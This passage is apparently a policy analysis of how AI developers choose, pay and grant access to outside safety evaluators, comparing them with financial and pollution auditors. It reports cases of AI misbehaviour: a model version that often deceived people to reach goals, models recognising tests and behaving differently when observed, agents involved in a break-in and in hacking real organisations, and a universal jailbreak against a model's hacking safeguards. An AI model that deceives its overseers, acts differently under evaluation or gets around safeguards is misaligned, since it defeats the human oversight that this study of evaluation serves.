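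Some evidence suggests that concern for their reputations makes auditors stricter with larger clients. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) found that, among companies that might be in financial trouble, auditors were more likely to warn that a large client might not survive than a small one. Larger clients also had less room to adjust their profits through accounting estimates. The paper attributes both results to auditors protecting their reputations, though large companies may also keep better accounts for other reasons.

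Enron shows a limit to this argument. It supplied less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so by the calculation above, the firm should have reported any fault with more than about a 1% chance of coming out. But the partner in charge of the Enron audit owed much of his standing in the firm to that one client. For him N was close to 1, and hiding a fault could be in his interest even if exposure was likely. Andersen's clients left after the scandal, too late to protect Enron's shareholders.

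A second defence is that auditors usually reach the right conclusion even when inspectors criticise their work. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) argues that audits should be judged by whether the opinion is accurate. It finds that US auditors do very well by that standard, and that investors lose little from accounts that companies later have to correct.

This is a fair objection to reading the deficiency rate as a failure rate. But an auditor can have a high accuracy rate while checking very little. If 3% of companies had seriously wrong accounts, an auditor who approved everyone without looking would still be right 97% of the time. Later corrections also include only the errors that somebody found.

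Audits of brokerage firms offer a rough comparison, because many brokerages are private companies with few outside investors reading their accounts. *Weak Incentives for Audit Quality* studies these audits on the theory that reputation and the risk of lawsuits motivate auditors to do good work. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, compared with 8% of the Big Four's audits of public companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Weak incentives could explain part of this gap, but so could less skilled auditors, and faults may not have been counted the same way in both groups.

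Reputation does most to keep auditors honest when they have many clients, outsiders can discover their mistakes, and clients want an honest auditor. In Gujarat, factories wanted a lenient one, so a reputation for leniency brought in business. AI evaluators fall short on the first condition because only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models.

### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

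The table shows how developers selected six evaluators for particular reviews in 2026 and what is known about their funding.

| Evaluator | Who chose it | Who pays | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | OpenAI | Donors | Free access to developers' products; offices shared with some of their staff |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Unclear for the OpenAI work | Former staff at OpenAI |
| Transluce, a nonprofit | OpenAI | Unclear for the OpenAI work | None reported |
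| Goodfire | OpenAI | Private investors; unclear for the OpenAI work | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it |
| SecureBio, a nonprofit | OpenAI | Unclear for the OpenAI work | None reported |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic | Accenture promotes Anthropic's products |

METR has gone furthest in refusing developers' money. It took no payment from OpenAI for its report on the Hugging Face break-in, according to CNBC (2026). In August 2026 it announced that donors had committed about $71 million over six months, compared with the $13.6 million it received in all of 2024. This funding makes it much easier for METR to turn down fees.

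An evaluator funded by donations still depends on AI companies for access to unreleased models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes METR's own disclosure that its need for such access, and its free use of companies' products, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Losing access would harm METR much as losing a client harms an accounting firm, so the calculation about N clients still applies. Donors who worry about AI might also give more to an evaluator that reports alarming results, which would push its reports in the opposite direction.

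Faculty's position is more like Andersen's. Anthropic pays for its embedded evaluators, and Faculty's parent company, Accenture, has a separate arrangement with Anthropic to get businesses to use Anthropic's AI tools. An adverse finding by Faculty could therefore put that arrangement at risk as well as the evaluation fee. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the potential conflict. Anthropic has defended paying directly on the grounds that the work is urgent, but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

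OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it had chosen METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire for its first embedded reviews. Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But an evaluator whose owners might sell it to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with developers, and other evaluators may now hope for similar offers.

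Developers also have more bargaining power than the people who review them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms". OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test Astra's biological capabilities before release, but SecureBio got four. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 are often necessary.

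People also move between auditors and developers. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI. Mikita Balesni went from Apollo to OpenAI, which dismissed him in autumn 2026. He and a colleague who was also dismissed believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

Excluding everyone with such ties could make reviews worse. A former employee who finds 80% of faults and reports 70% of those would report 56% of all faults, compared with 48% for the independent auditor in the first example. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has worked on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that qualified people will probably have crossed paths professionally with those they assess.

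Conflicts of interest that come from shares are easier to manage than those that come from friendships. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees often hold stock in a developer that they can't sell for years. Someone with $2 million of this stock would lose $100,000 if an adverse finding cut the share price by 5%. An evaluator can keep that person off reviews of their former employer and still use their expertise elsewhere.

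### Pooled fees

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at 2025 spending levels. An evaluator that upset one developer could still get work from the fund.

The main objection is that the companies could put pressure on the fund. If four developers contributed equally to a voluntary fund, any one could threaten to withdraw a quarter of the fund's budget. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run it, with advice from industry and civil society, but that wouldn't stop a company from leaving. The fee could be made compulsory by law, like the fees that pay for the PCAOB. The changes at the PCAOB show that control would then matter as much as funding, because whoever appoints the fund's managers could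 make it lenient.

### Assignment by a third party

Gujarat's reform stopped factories from choosing their own auditors, so auditors no longer gained work from a reputation for leniency. Someone other than the AI developer could likewise assign its evaluators.

But pollution auditors are much easier to swap than AI evaluators. The Gujarat auditors all measured the same pollutants in the same way, and 42 firms took part in the first year. Only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI models, and a random draw might send specialists in biology to test a model's hacking ability. Assigning evaluators at random within each speciality would avoid that, but some specialities may have only two or three qualified teams, so developers could still build a relationship with each of them.

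### Public funding

Governments could pay evaluators or employ them directly. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues) compares how nine high-risk industries arrange their audits, and finds that public bodies tend to be more involved where risks are severe and uncertain, claims are expensive to check and the information is sensitive. It recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, and leave audits of company management and security mostly to private firms under public oversight.

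Stein and colleagues worry mainly that public bodies are less flexible. They think a large country might need hundreds of specialists, whom a government may struggle to hire quickly. Their study describes how industries divide the work but did not measure which arrangement works best, so it can't show that public bodies' extra independence would make up for the slower hiring. Public reviewers also answer to politicians, who may want a national industry to grow quickly.

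### Licensed private verifiers

Under another plan, governments would set safety goals and license private organisations to check whether developers meet them. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, calls them independent verification organisations. California passed a law on them in September 2026, and a bill in Congress would require the largest developers to hire one. Supporters argue that private specialists understand the technology better than officials do and can update their standards faster.

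AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under most of these plans the developer would still choose and pay its verifier. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, agrees that verifiers who depend on developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff", but thinks government oversight would prevent it.

Evidence from other industries suggests that licensing auditors is not enough to make their reports reliable. New York licensed its garages, and Gujarat certified its auditors and could revoke their certification, yet the garages and auditors still passed many polluters. Oversight would be more convincing if the government repeated a random sample of each verifier's tests and withdrew the licences of verifiers that missed or hid serious faults.

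### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers favors requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that their assessors have money at stake, as early boiler insurers did. A developer could still look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would have to pay if it misjudged the risk.

The main weakness is that an insurer cares only about losses it might have to pay. Suppose a policy covers up to $1 billion, a disaster would cost the public $100 billion, and a thorough inspection would cut the chance of that disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The inspection is worth $500 million to the public (0.5% of $100 billion) but only $5 million to the insurer (0.5% of $1 billion). If the inspection cost $20 million, the insurer would skip it. Raising the policy limit would help, but only as far as insurers could afford to pay. Insurance is therefore better suited to frequent, limited harms, such as fraud or faulty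 software, than to the rare disasters that worry many AI researchers most.

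## What evaluators can see inside AI companies, and how many there are

Even an evaluator with no financial reason to please a developer can report only what the developer lets it see. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work, METR relied on internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

Outside evaluators gained more access in 2026. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test models they used internally and read the models' written reasoning, or chain of thought. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's summary, says the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. By the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", or roughly what the company's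 own safety staff can see.

### The arrangements compared

The table covers eight arrangements from 2026. Most of their terms come from the organisations' own announcements, including Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Press reports fill some of the gaps. Redwood Research, which took part in two of the arrangements, is a safety nonprofit like METR. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

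| Arrangement | Staff | Duration | What they can examine | Access to employees | Publication and redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, pilot | One from each | 21 July to 11 August | Internal code and documentation | Some technical staff | Broad summary only; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions on their own |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, Hugging Face investigation | Two from METR, one from Redwood | Six days on site | Records of what the AI agents did | A technical contact at OpenAI | Report published in August |
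| METR at Anthropic, study of how much AI speeds up research | Unclear | About 11 weeks, ending in late October | Internal data, including test scores for unreleased models | Interviews | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could disclose that it had |
| METR at Anthropic, embedded team | Six | From October | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
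| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six | Four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Employees OpenAI has approved in advance | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI, from November | Unclear | Unclear | Saved versions of a model and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unclear | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
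| Transluce at OpenAI | Unclear; OpenAI approves each person | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents | Researchers who can provide context | Own report, but nothing on models used only inside OpenAI; OpenAI can request redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | The internal workings of models during training | Unclear | Some findings, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

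The pilot by METR and Redwood involved about six person-weeks of work, while Apollo's team will have about 100. But extra time helps less if the developer has already decided what the evaluators may look at. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

### Anthropic's three tiers

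Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, according to Reuters. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The third tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only evaluator in it.

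SecureBio, a first-tier evaluator, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review, so SecureBio has a reason not to annoy the company. If a first-tier evaluator publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it was satisfied, hasn't finished or didn't get permission.

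A developer's veto over publication, like a reviewer's veto over a release, is hard to assess when it goes unused. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic block or redact it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed only minor wording and some details of method, without affecting their conclusions. That is reassuring about what happened after Anthropic saw the draft, but it can't show whether the reviewers had written the draft more gently because they knew Anthropic could block it, which would be an anticipated reaction on the evaluator's side.

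The terms seem to have been hard to negotiate. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

### What redactions take away

METR's study of research at Anthropic shows that redactions can remove important evidence from a report even when the evaluator is free to reach its own conclusions. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted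 most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Readers therefore have to take much of the estimate on trust. METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own researchers disagreed about some of them, so a reader who could see the data might side with the minority.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic would also have a commercial reason to make it, and McCandlish acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive.

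The researcher Ajeya Cotra had already argued against relying on private judgement of this kind. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, pointed out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. If Cotra is right, researchers need shared evidence to develop better methods, and a trusted evaluator's summary can't replace it. Publishing the evidence after a delay might partly address both concerns, since a method for speeding up research probably loses much of its commercial value once rivals have found it themselves.

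The redactions did not prevent METR from disagreeing with the company. In its companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could also describe every redaction that had mattered to its conclusions. In the earlier pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report and published only a summary. They could not independently reveal what OpenAI had redacted from it, according to Reuters.

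Transluce's terms also bar it from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even if the results contain no trade secrets. The break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was still testing the models involved, so under a rule like this the public report might leave out the models that most need attention. However, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. This gives the committee a source of information other than management, which could help it decide when to refuse a release.

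### Whether OpenAI has kept Sam Altman's promise

On 12 September 2026 Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators. OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November, and many AI safety researchers said they fell well short.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that each evaluator had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report, also quotes her complaint that none could read Slack, the messaging system where employees discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee.

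Pre-approval could keep evaluators away from the people who know most. Suppose that five of a company's 500 researchers know about a serious problem, and the company approves 20 researchers to talk to evaluators. If it chose the 20 at random, there would be only about a 19% chance that they included anyone who knew, and a company that wanted to hide the problem could leave all five off the list. If all 500 could approach the evaluators privately, and each of the five had a 30% chance of doing so, there would be an 83% chance that at least one would come forward.

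The evaluations are also narrow in scope. thezvi observes that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would cover less than METR had proposed. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, criticised the company for setting different terms for each evaluator and keeping the final say over much of what they investigate.

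OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to talk to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, which included independent assessments of its safety controls.

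The agreements may well satisfy the accord, but they don't yet provide employee-like access. The best evidence is Transluce's statement that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce chose to take part and had little to gain by understating its access.

OpenAI could still keep the promise later. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions. That information would help show whether evaluation changes what OpenAI does. The two organisations have not finalised the terms of the assessment.

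Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects the public from rumours and the company from one employee's misunderstanding. But an employee's account of, say, a manager ignoring a warning might never be published if no document records it. Apollo can still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

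### The three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, between Altman's promise and the agreements. All three had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated it.

Two of the three blame their contact with evaluators, while OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. To judge which account is right, outsiders would need to know what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. The two accounts may describe the same conduct, if the researchers shared information that was useful to an evaluator but that the rules did not allow them to share.

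All three see the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni, another of the three, said that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they had to after what Altman had said. Both men have a dispute with their former employer, so their view of its motives deserves some caution, but they could see the negotiations.

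Whatever the reason for them, the dismissals could make other employees less willing to talk, because those who aren't sure what the rules allow may decide that saying nothing is safest. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This is a better starting point, but it would be more convincing with a written promise that nobody will lose their job for answering an evaluator's questions in good faith.

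### Where current practice falls on the AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors take less on trust and examine more of the company.

- At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly judge a particular AI system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a baseline for developers of advanced AI in general.
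- At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company as a whole. This is the paper's near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4, the two levels that are not yet feasible, would take this further, until at AAL-4 auditors could rule out significant deception.

Suppose a developer claims that it monitors everything its AI agents do. An auditor at AAL-1 might test the monitor and read the company's description of how staff use it. At AAL-2, the auditor might also search internal records and interview staff to find out whether any team runs agents without the monitor. At AAL-4, the auditor would need to be able to tell if the company had falsified the records.

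The best practice was at AAL-1 when the scale came out in January 2026, but METR's embedded team at Anthropic now comes closer to AAL-2, because it can look things up in internal systems and report on the company's practices and incidents as well as its models. The team would probably not cover the full audit scope proposed in the paper, which includes misuse, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. OpenAI's evaluators will see a good deal of non-public material, but each will answer a narrow question, so their work is nearer to AAL-1.

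None of these arrangements could rule out deliberate deception. For example, an evaluator that receives a company's test scores for unreleased models usually can't be sure the company ran no other tests. Staff at METR, Apollo and Transluce also helped write the scale, and they have a stake in more auditing. The scale's distinctions are still useful, but an outside body should do the grading if companies start to advertise their levels.

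### What METR asked for in October

In October 2026, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish their assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, METR wanted access to code, including training code, and computing systems similar to what an employee studying the same questions would have. It also asked to analyse incidents inside companies, giving the Hugging Face break-in as an example.

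Anthropic's agreement with METR meets much of this. OpenAI's agreements do better on openness than on access. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and Transluce will report which of its requests OpenAI declined. But Apollo can't have substantive private conversations with employees who aren't on OpenAI's approved list, and OpenAI's November agreement with METR does not include the broad survey of misbehaviour that METR had proposed.

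When evaluators disclose the limits of their work, readers can judge how much weight to give a conclusion. For example, evaluators might report that they found no sign of models trying to undermine their safeguards, but that OpenAI had refused to provide its records of internal use. Readers would then know not to rely on the report for that question, though they still wouldn't know what the records contained.

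### Six people and 70,000 messages

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed METR's access to Anthropic but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with reports, test results and training records. He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure.

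The Hugging Face investigation supports his point. The agents involved exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Not For Private Gain. If the three investigators had spent six eight-hour days on site only reading these, they would have had about seven seconds for each one.

California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, says the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If each took the same 18 person-days of on-site work, a team of six would need about 240 working days, roughly a year, to investigate them all. Many of the other incidents were probably smaller, but the agents in the Hugging Face case left more evidence than the investigators could read.

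More staff would help, though the dozens of examiners at JPMorgan still missed the risky trades in London. A small team that can choose what to examine may learn more than a large one that reads only what the company gives it. But it needs good leads, which is another reason to let employees speak to it freely. Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators "find your blind spots".

### Relying on AI to read the evidence

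The investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, they admitted in their report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output often left out key details or was wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

Reading a random sample by hand is more reliable, but only for finding common problems. Suppose the investigators read 600 of the 70,000 messages and files. If one in 200 revealed a particular problem, they would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If only ten of the 70,000 did, the chance would fall to about 8%. An AI agent that read everything and recognised half of the items that revealed the problem would almost certainly find at least one of the ten, assuming its mistakes were independent.

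Investigators can therefore learn more from unreliable agents than from a small sample, as long as they know roughly how unreliable the agents are. They could measure this by planting faults in the records. People would also need to check the agents' flags, since an investigator with 5,000 false alarms is not much better off than one with 70,000 unread messages.

### Short tests and models that notice them

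Even an accurate finding can be out of date by the time outsiders read it. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that conclusions expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. METR's review of Anthropic's July models came out almost four months later. In their pilot, METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding the system while they worked. OpenAI later told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its main safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published.

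*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's seven principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A short delay can keep attackers from exploiting a weakness, but an open-ended one would let a developer put off publishing bad results. A fixed deadline would reduce both risks, especially if the evaluator then returned to check the repair.

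Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo, the model told its testers in one clumsy test that it thought they were testing it. G4Media's *„Cred că mă testați”*, citing The Guardian, reports that the model showed this sort of awareness in about 13% of automated tests.

A 13% recognition rate need not distort the results much. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary situations but never when it recognises a test. Evaluators would see it misbehave in 8.7% of tests if it recognised 13% of them, but in only 1% if it recognised 90%. However, the 13% figure is for an older model, and it would leave out any test the model recognised without showing it.

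Apollo's work at OpenAI could partly get around this problem, because one of its tasks is to find out whether models tried to undermine their safeguards during ordinary internal use. A model doing real work would have less reason to suspect that it is being evaluated than one in a staged test. It might still behave well because it knows that OpenAI monitors its work, and Apollo can examine only the records OpenAI provides. Better-designed tests alone may not show how a model behaves when it believes it is unobserved, which is a strong argument for broad access to internal records.

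### Evaluators' own mistakes

Tests of dangerous abilities can do harm if the people running them make mistakes, even when an independent firm is involved. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests run with Irregular, an outside evaluator. After the summer's incidents, METR checked its own evaluations, and an initial scan found no evidence of agents hacking anyone outside its tests (METR, 2026).

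METR has had security problems of a different kind. In March 2026, attackers stole a digital key that gave them access to public AI models at METR's expense. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

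These incidents make the developers' fear of leaks more credible. An evaluator that works for several companies could hold secrets from all of them but have far less money to spend on security than any one of them. In the METR and Redwood pilot, OpenAI addressed this risk by accompanying the two researchers on site and giving them devices that never left the premises. Such controls protect information without limiting what evaluators can examine. The risk of leaks is a weaker reason to bar an evaluator from talking freely to employees, because an evaluator trusted with unreleased models already knows things that a rival would want.

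## What followed when evaluators of AI models raised objections

Evaluators with limited access have still found serious faults in AI models, and developers have acted on some of what they found. The table lists five cases in which someone outside the company objected or disagreed. Only the US government, in the last case, could force the developer to act.

| Model or report | Reviewer and its power | Finding | What the developer changed | Whether anyone outside checked the change |
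|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Apollo Research; could advise | An early version was too deceptive to deploy | Anthropic trained the model further | Anthropic reported no repeat of Apollo's tests |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | METR, SecureBio and a computer scientist; could advise | Gaps in how OpenAI estimated worst-case misuse | OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations | OpenAI published its own count |
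| Anthropic's risk reports, 2025 and 2026 | METR; could advise and publish | The risk was low, but some of the reasoning was doubtful | No known change to a model | Nothing to check |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | UK AI Security Institute; could advise and publish | A general way past the safeguards against hacking | OpenAI updated the safeguards | The institute tried but could not |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | US Commerce Department; could restrict access by order | Amazon researchers had got past a safeguard | Anthropic added a new safeguard | Yes, a government institute did, by Anthropic's account |

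### The safeguards on GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in April 2026. The model was good at hacking, so OpenAI relied on safeguards to stop ordinary users from getting dangerous help, and let vetted security professionals apply for fewer restrictions. Anthropic had not released Mythos, a model of similar ability, to the public.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.5 before its launch. According to OpenAI's system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, AISI received a version representative of the release version and another that refused fewer requests. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours.

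AISI also tried to defeat the safeguards. Its experts needed six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets a model to comply with many kinds of forbidden request, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the method worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged.

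OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. A configuration problem kept AISI from verifying how well the final version worked, and OpenAI released the model without that check. OpenAI said its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak they had verified. This is some evidence that known attacks had stopped working, but weaker evidence that new ones would fail. AISI had just found a new one in less than a working day.

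A quick retest would not have settled whether the updates worked either. Suppose an expert team has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every hour it works, and needed six hours on average before the updates. If the updates achieved nothing, the team would still find no jailbreak in a second six-hour test 37% of the time. If they made the task ten times harder, it would find none about 90% of the time. Finding no jailbreak would therefore be only about 2.5 times as likely with the improved safeguard as with the unimproved one. To have a 95% chance of finding a jailbreak that takes 60 hours on average, the team would have to work for about 180 hours.

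Several outside groups had tested what the model could do, so Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, went a little too far when he wrote that the public had only OpenAI's word that it was safe to release. But he was right about the final safeguards against hacking, because the public knew about the outside testing OpenAI cited only through OpenAI's account. SecureBio, which tested the model's knowledge of biology, did not systematically examine whether users could get round the safeguards, and the versions it tested differed slightly from the released one.

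AISI's lack of a veto mattered most at this point. If OpenAI had needed AISI's approval, the configuration problem would have delayed the launch until someone fixed it. AISI's objection did lead OpenAI to change the safeguards, but OpenAI went ahead with the launch while it was still unknown whether the changes were good enough, and AISI could not insist on finding out.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

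Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that the model deceived people very often when doing so would help it reach a goal. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, publicly or internally. Anthropic published the advice in the system card when it released a later version in May 2025.

Apollo's advice may not have changed what Anthropic did, even though this looks like a refusal that the developer obeyed. Anthropic wrote that Apollo's findings resembled problems it had already seen in its own tests of the early version, so it might have trained the model further whatever Apollo said. Developers also don't normally release early versions. Apollo's advice may have made Anthropic take the problem more seriously, but the published account doesn't show by how much.

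Anthropic also acknowledged that it had not repeated Apollo's tests on newer versions of the model. It was confident that the released model was no more deceptive than others on the market, because results on related tests had improved dramatically. That inference is sensible, but the developer was judging a fault that an outsider had found, and Apollo could have checked the inference by running the same tests again.

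Early testing gives a developer time to fix problems, but the results apply to a version that won't be released. Testing the final version avoids this but leaves almost no time for fixes, as happened with GPT-5.5. Evaluators therefore need to test the model early and again just before release. If their contract provides only for the early test, the developer decides for itself whether it has dealt with their objection.

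### Recommendations on OpenAI's open-weight models

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Anyone can download such models and modify their parameters, including to train away their safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the main safety question was whether a malicious user could retrain gpt-oss to reach what the company classes as "High" capability in areas such as biology or hacking.

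OpenAI tried to find out by retraining the model in this way itself. It then asked outsiders to review the method over several weeks rather than repeat the experiment. OpenAI argued that a review would be more productive because few organisations outside the major developers had the equipment and expertise to run such experiments.

METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations, according to the model card for gpt-oss. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, 9 from the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent and 2 from the other 10. This suggests that it paid attention to the reviewers' priorities. The changes included a new evaluation and clearer reporting.

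OpenAI also recorded its reasons for rejecting recommendations, so other experts can judge whether those reasons were good. Few developers have told the public this much about what they did with outside advice. The total of 11 is less useful, because a clarifying edit counts as much as a new experiment, and one of the three urgent recommendations that OpenAI turned down could matter more than all the edits.

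The reviewers advised OpenAI on how to measure the danger, not on whether to release the models. Their advice may have made OpenAI's estimate better, but the estimate still came from experiments OpenAI had run. A reviewer in this position can spot a badly designed test but would have trouble noticing that a well-designed one was run carelessly.

### METR's disagreements with Anthropic

METR has mostly agreed with Anthropic about how dangerous Anthropic's models are. In 2025 it agreed that the risk of the models sabotaging the company's work was very low, but doubted parts of the company's argument and evidence. In 2026 it again agreed that the risk was low, but doubted that the July models were still below the early warning threshold.

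That second disagreement could have practical consequences, because an early warning threshold is meant to make a developer strengthen its precautions before the danger becomes serious. If METR is right, Anthropic should be preparing sooner, even though both think the present risk is low. METR could publish its view but could not make Anthropic adopt it.

METR's objections make its agreement easier to believe. A long risk report is bound to contain some weak arguments, so a reviewer that agreed with all of it probably wouldn't have read it closely. But none of these reviews concluded that Anthropic should have withheld a model. They show that METR will publicly dispute Anthropic's reasoning, and leave open how Anthropic would respond if METR told it to withhold one.

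### Who suspended Claude Fable 5

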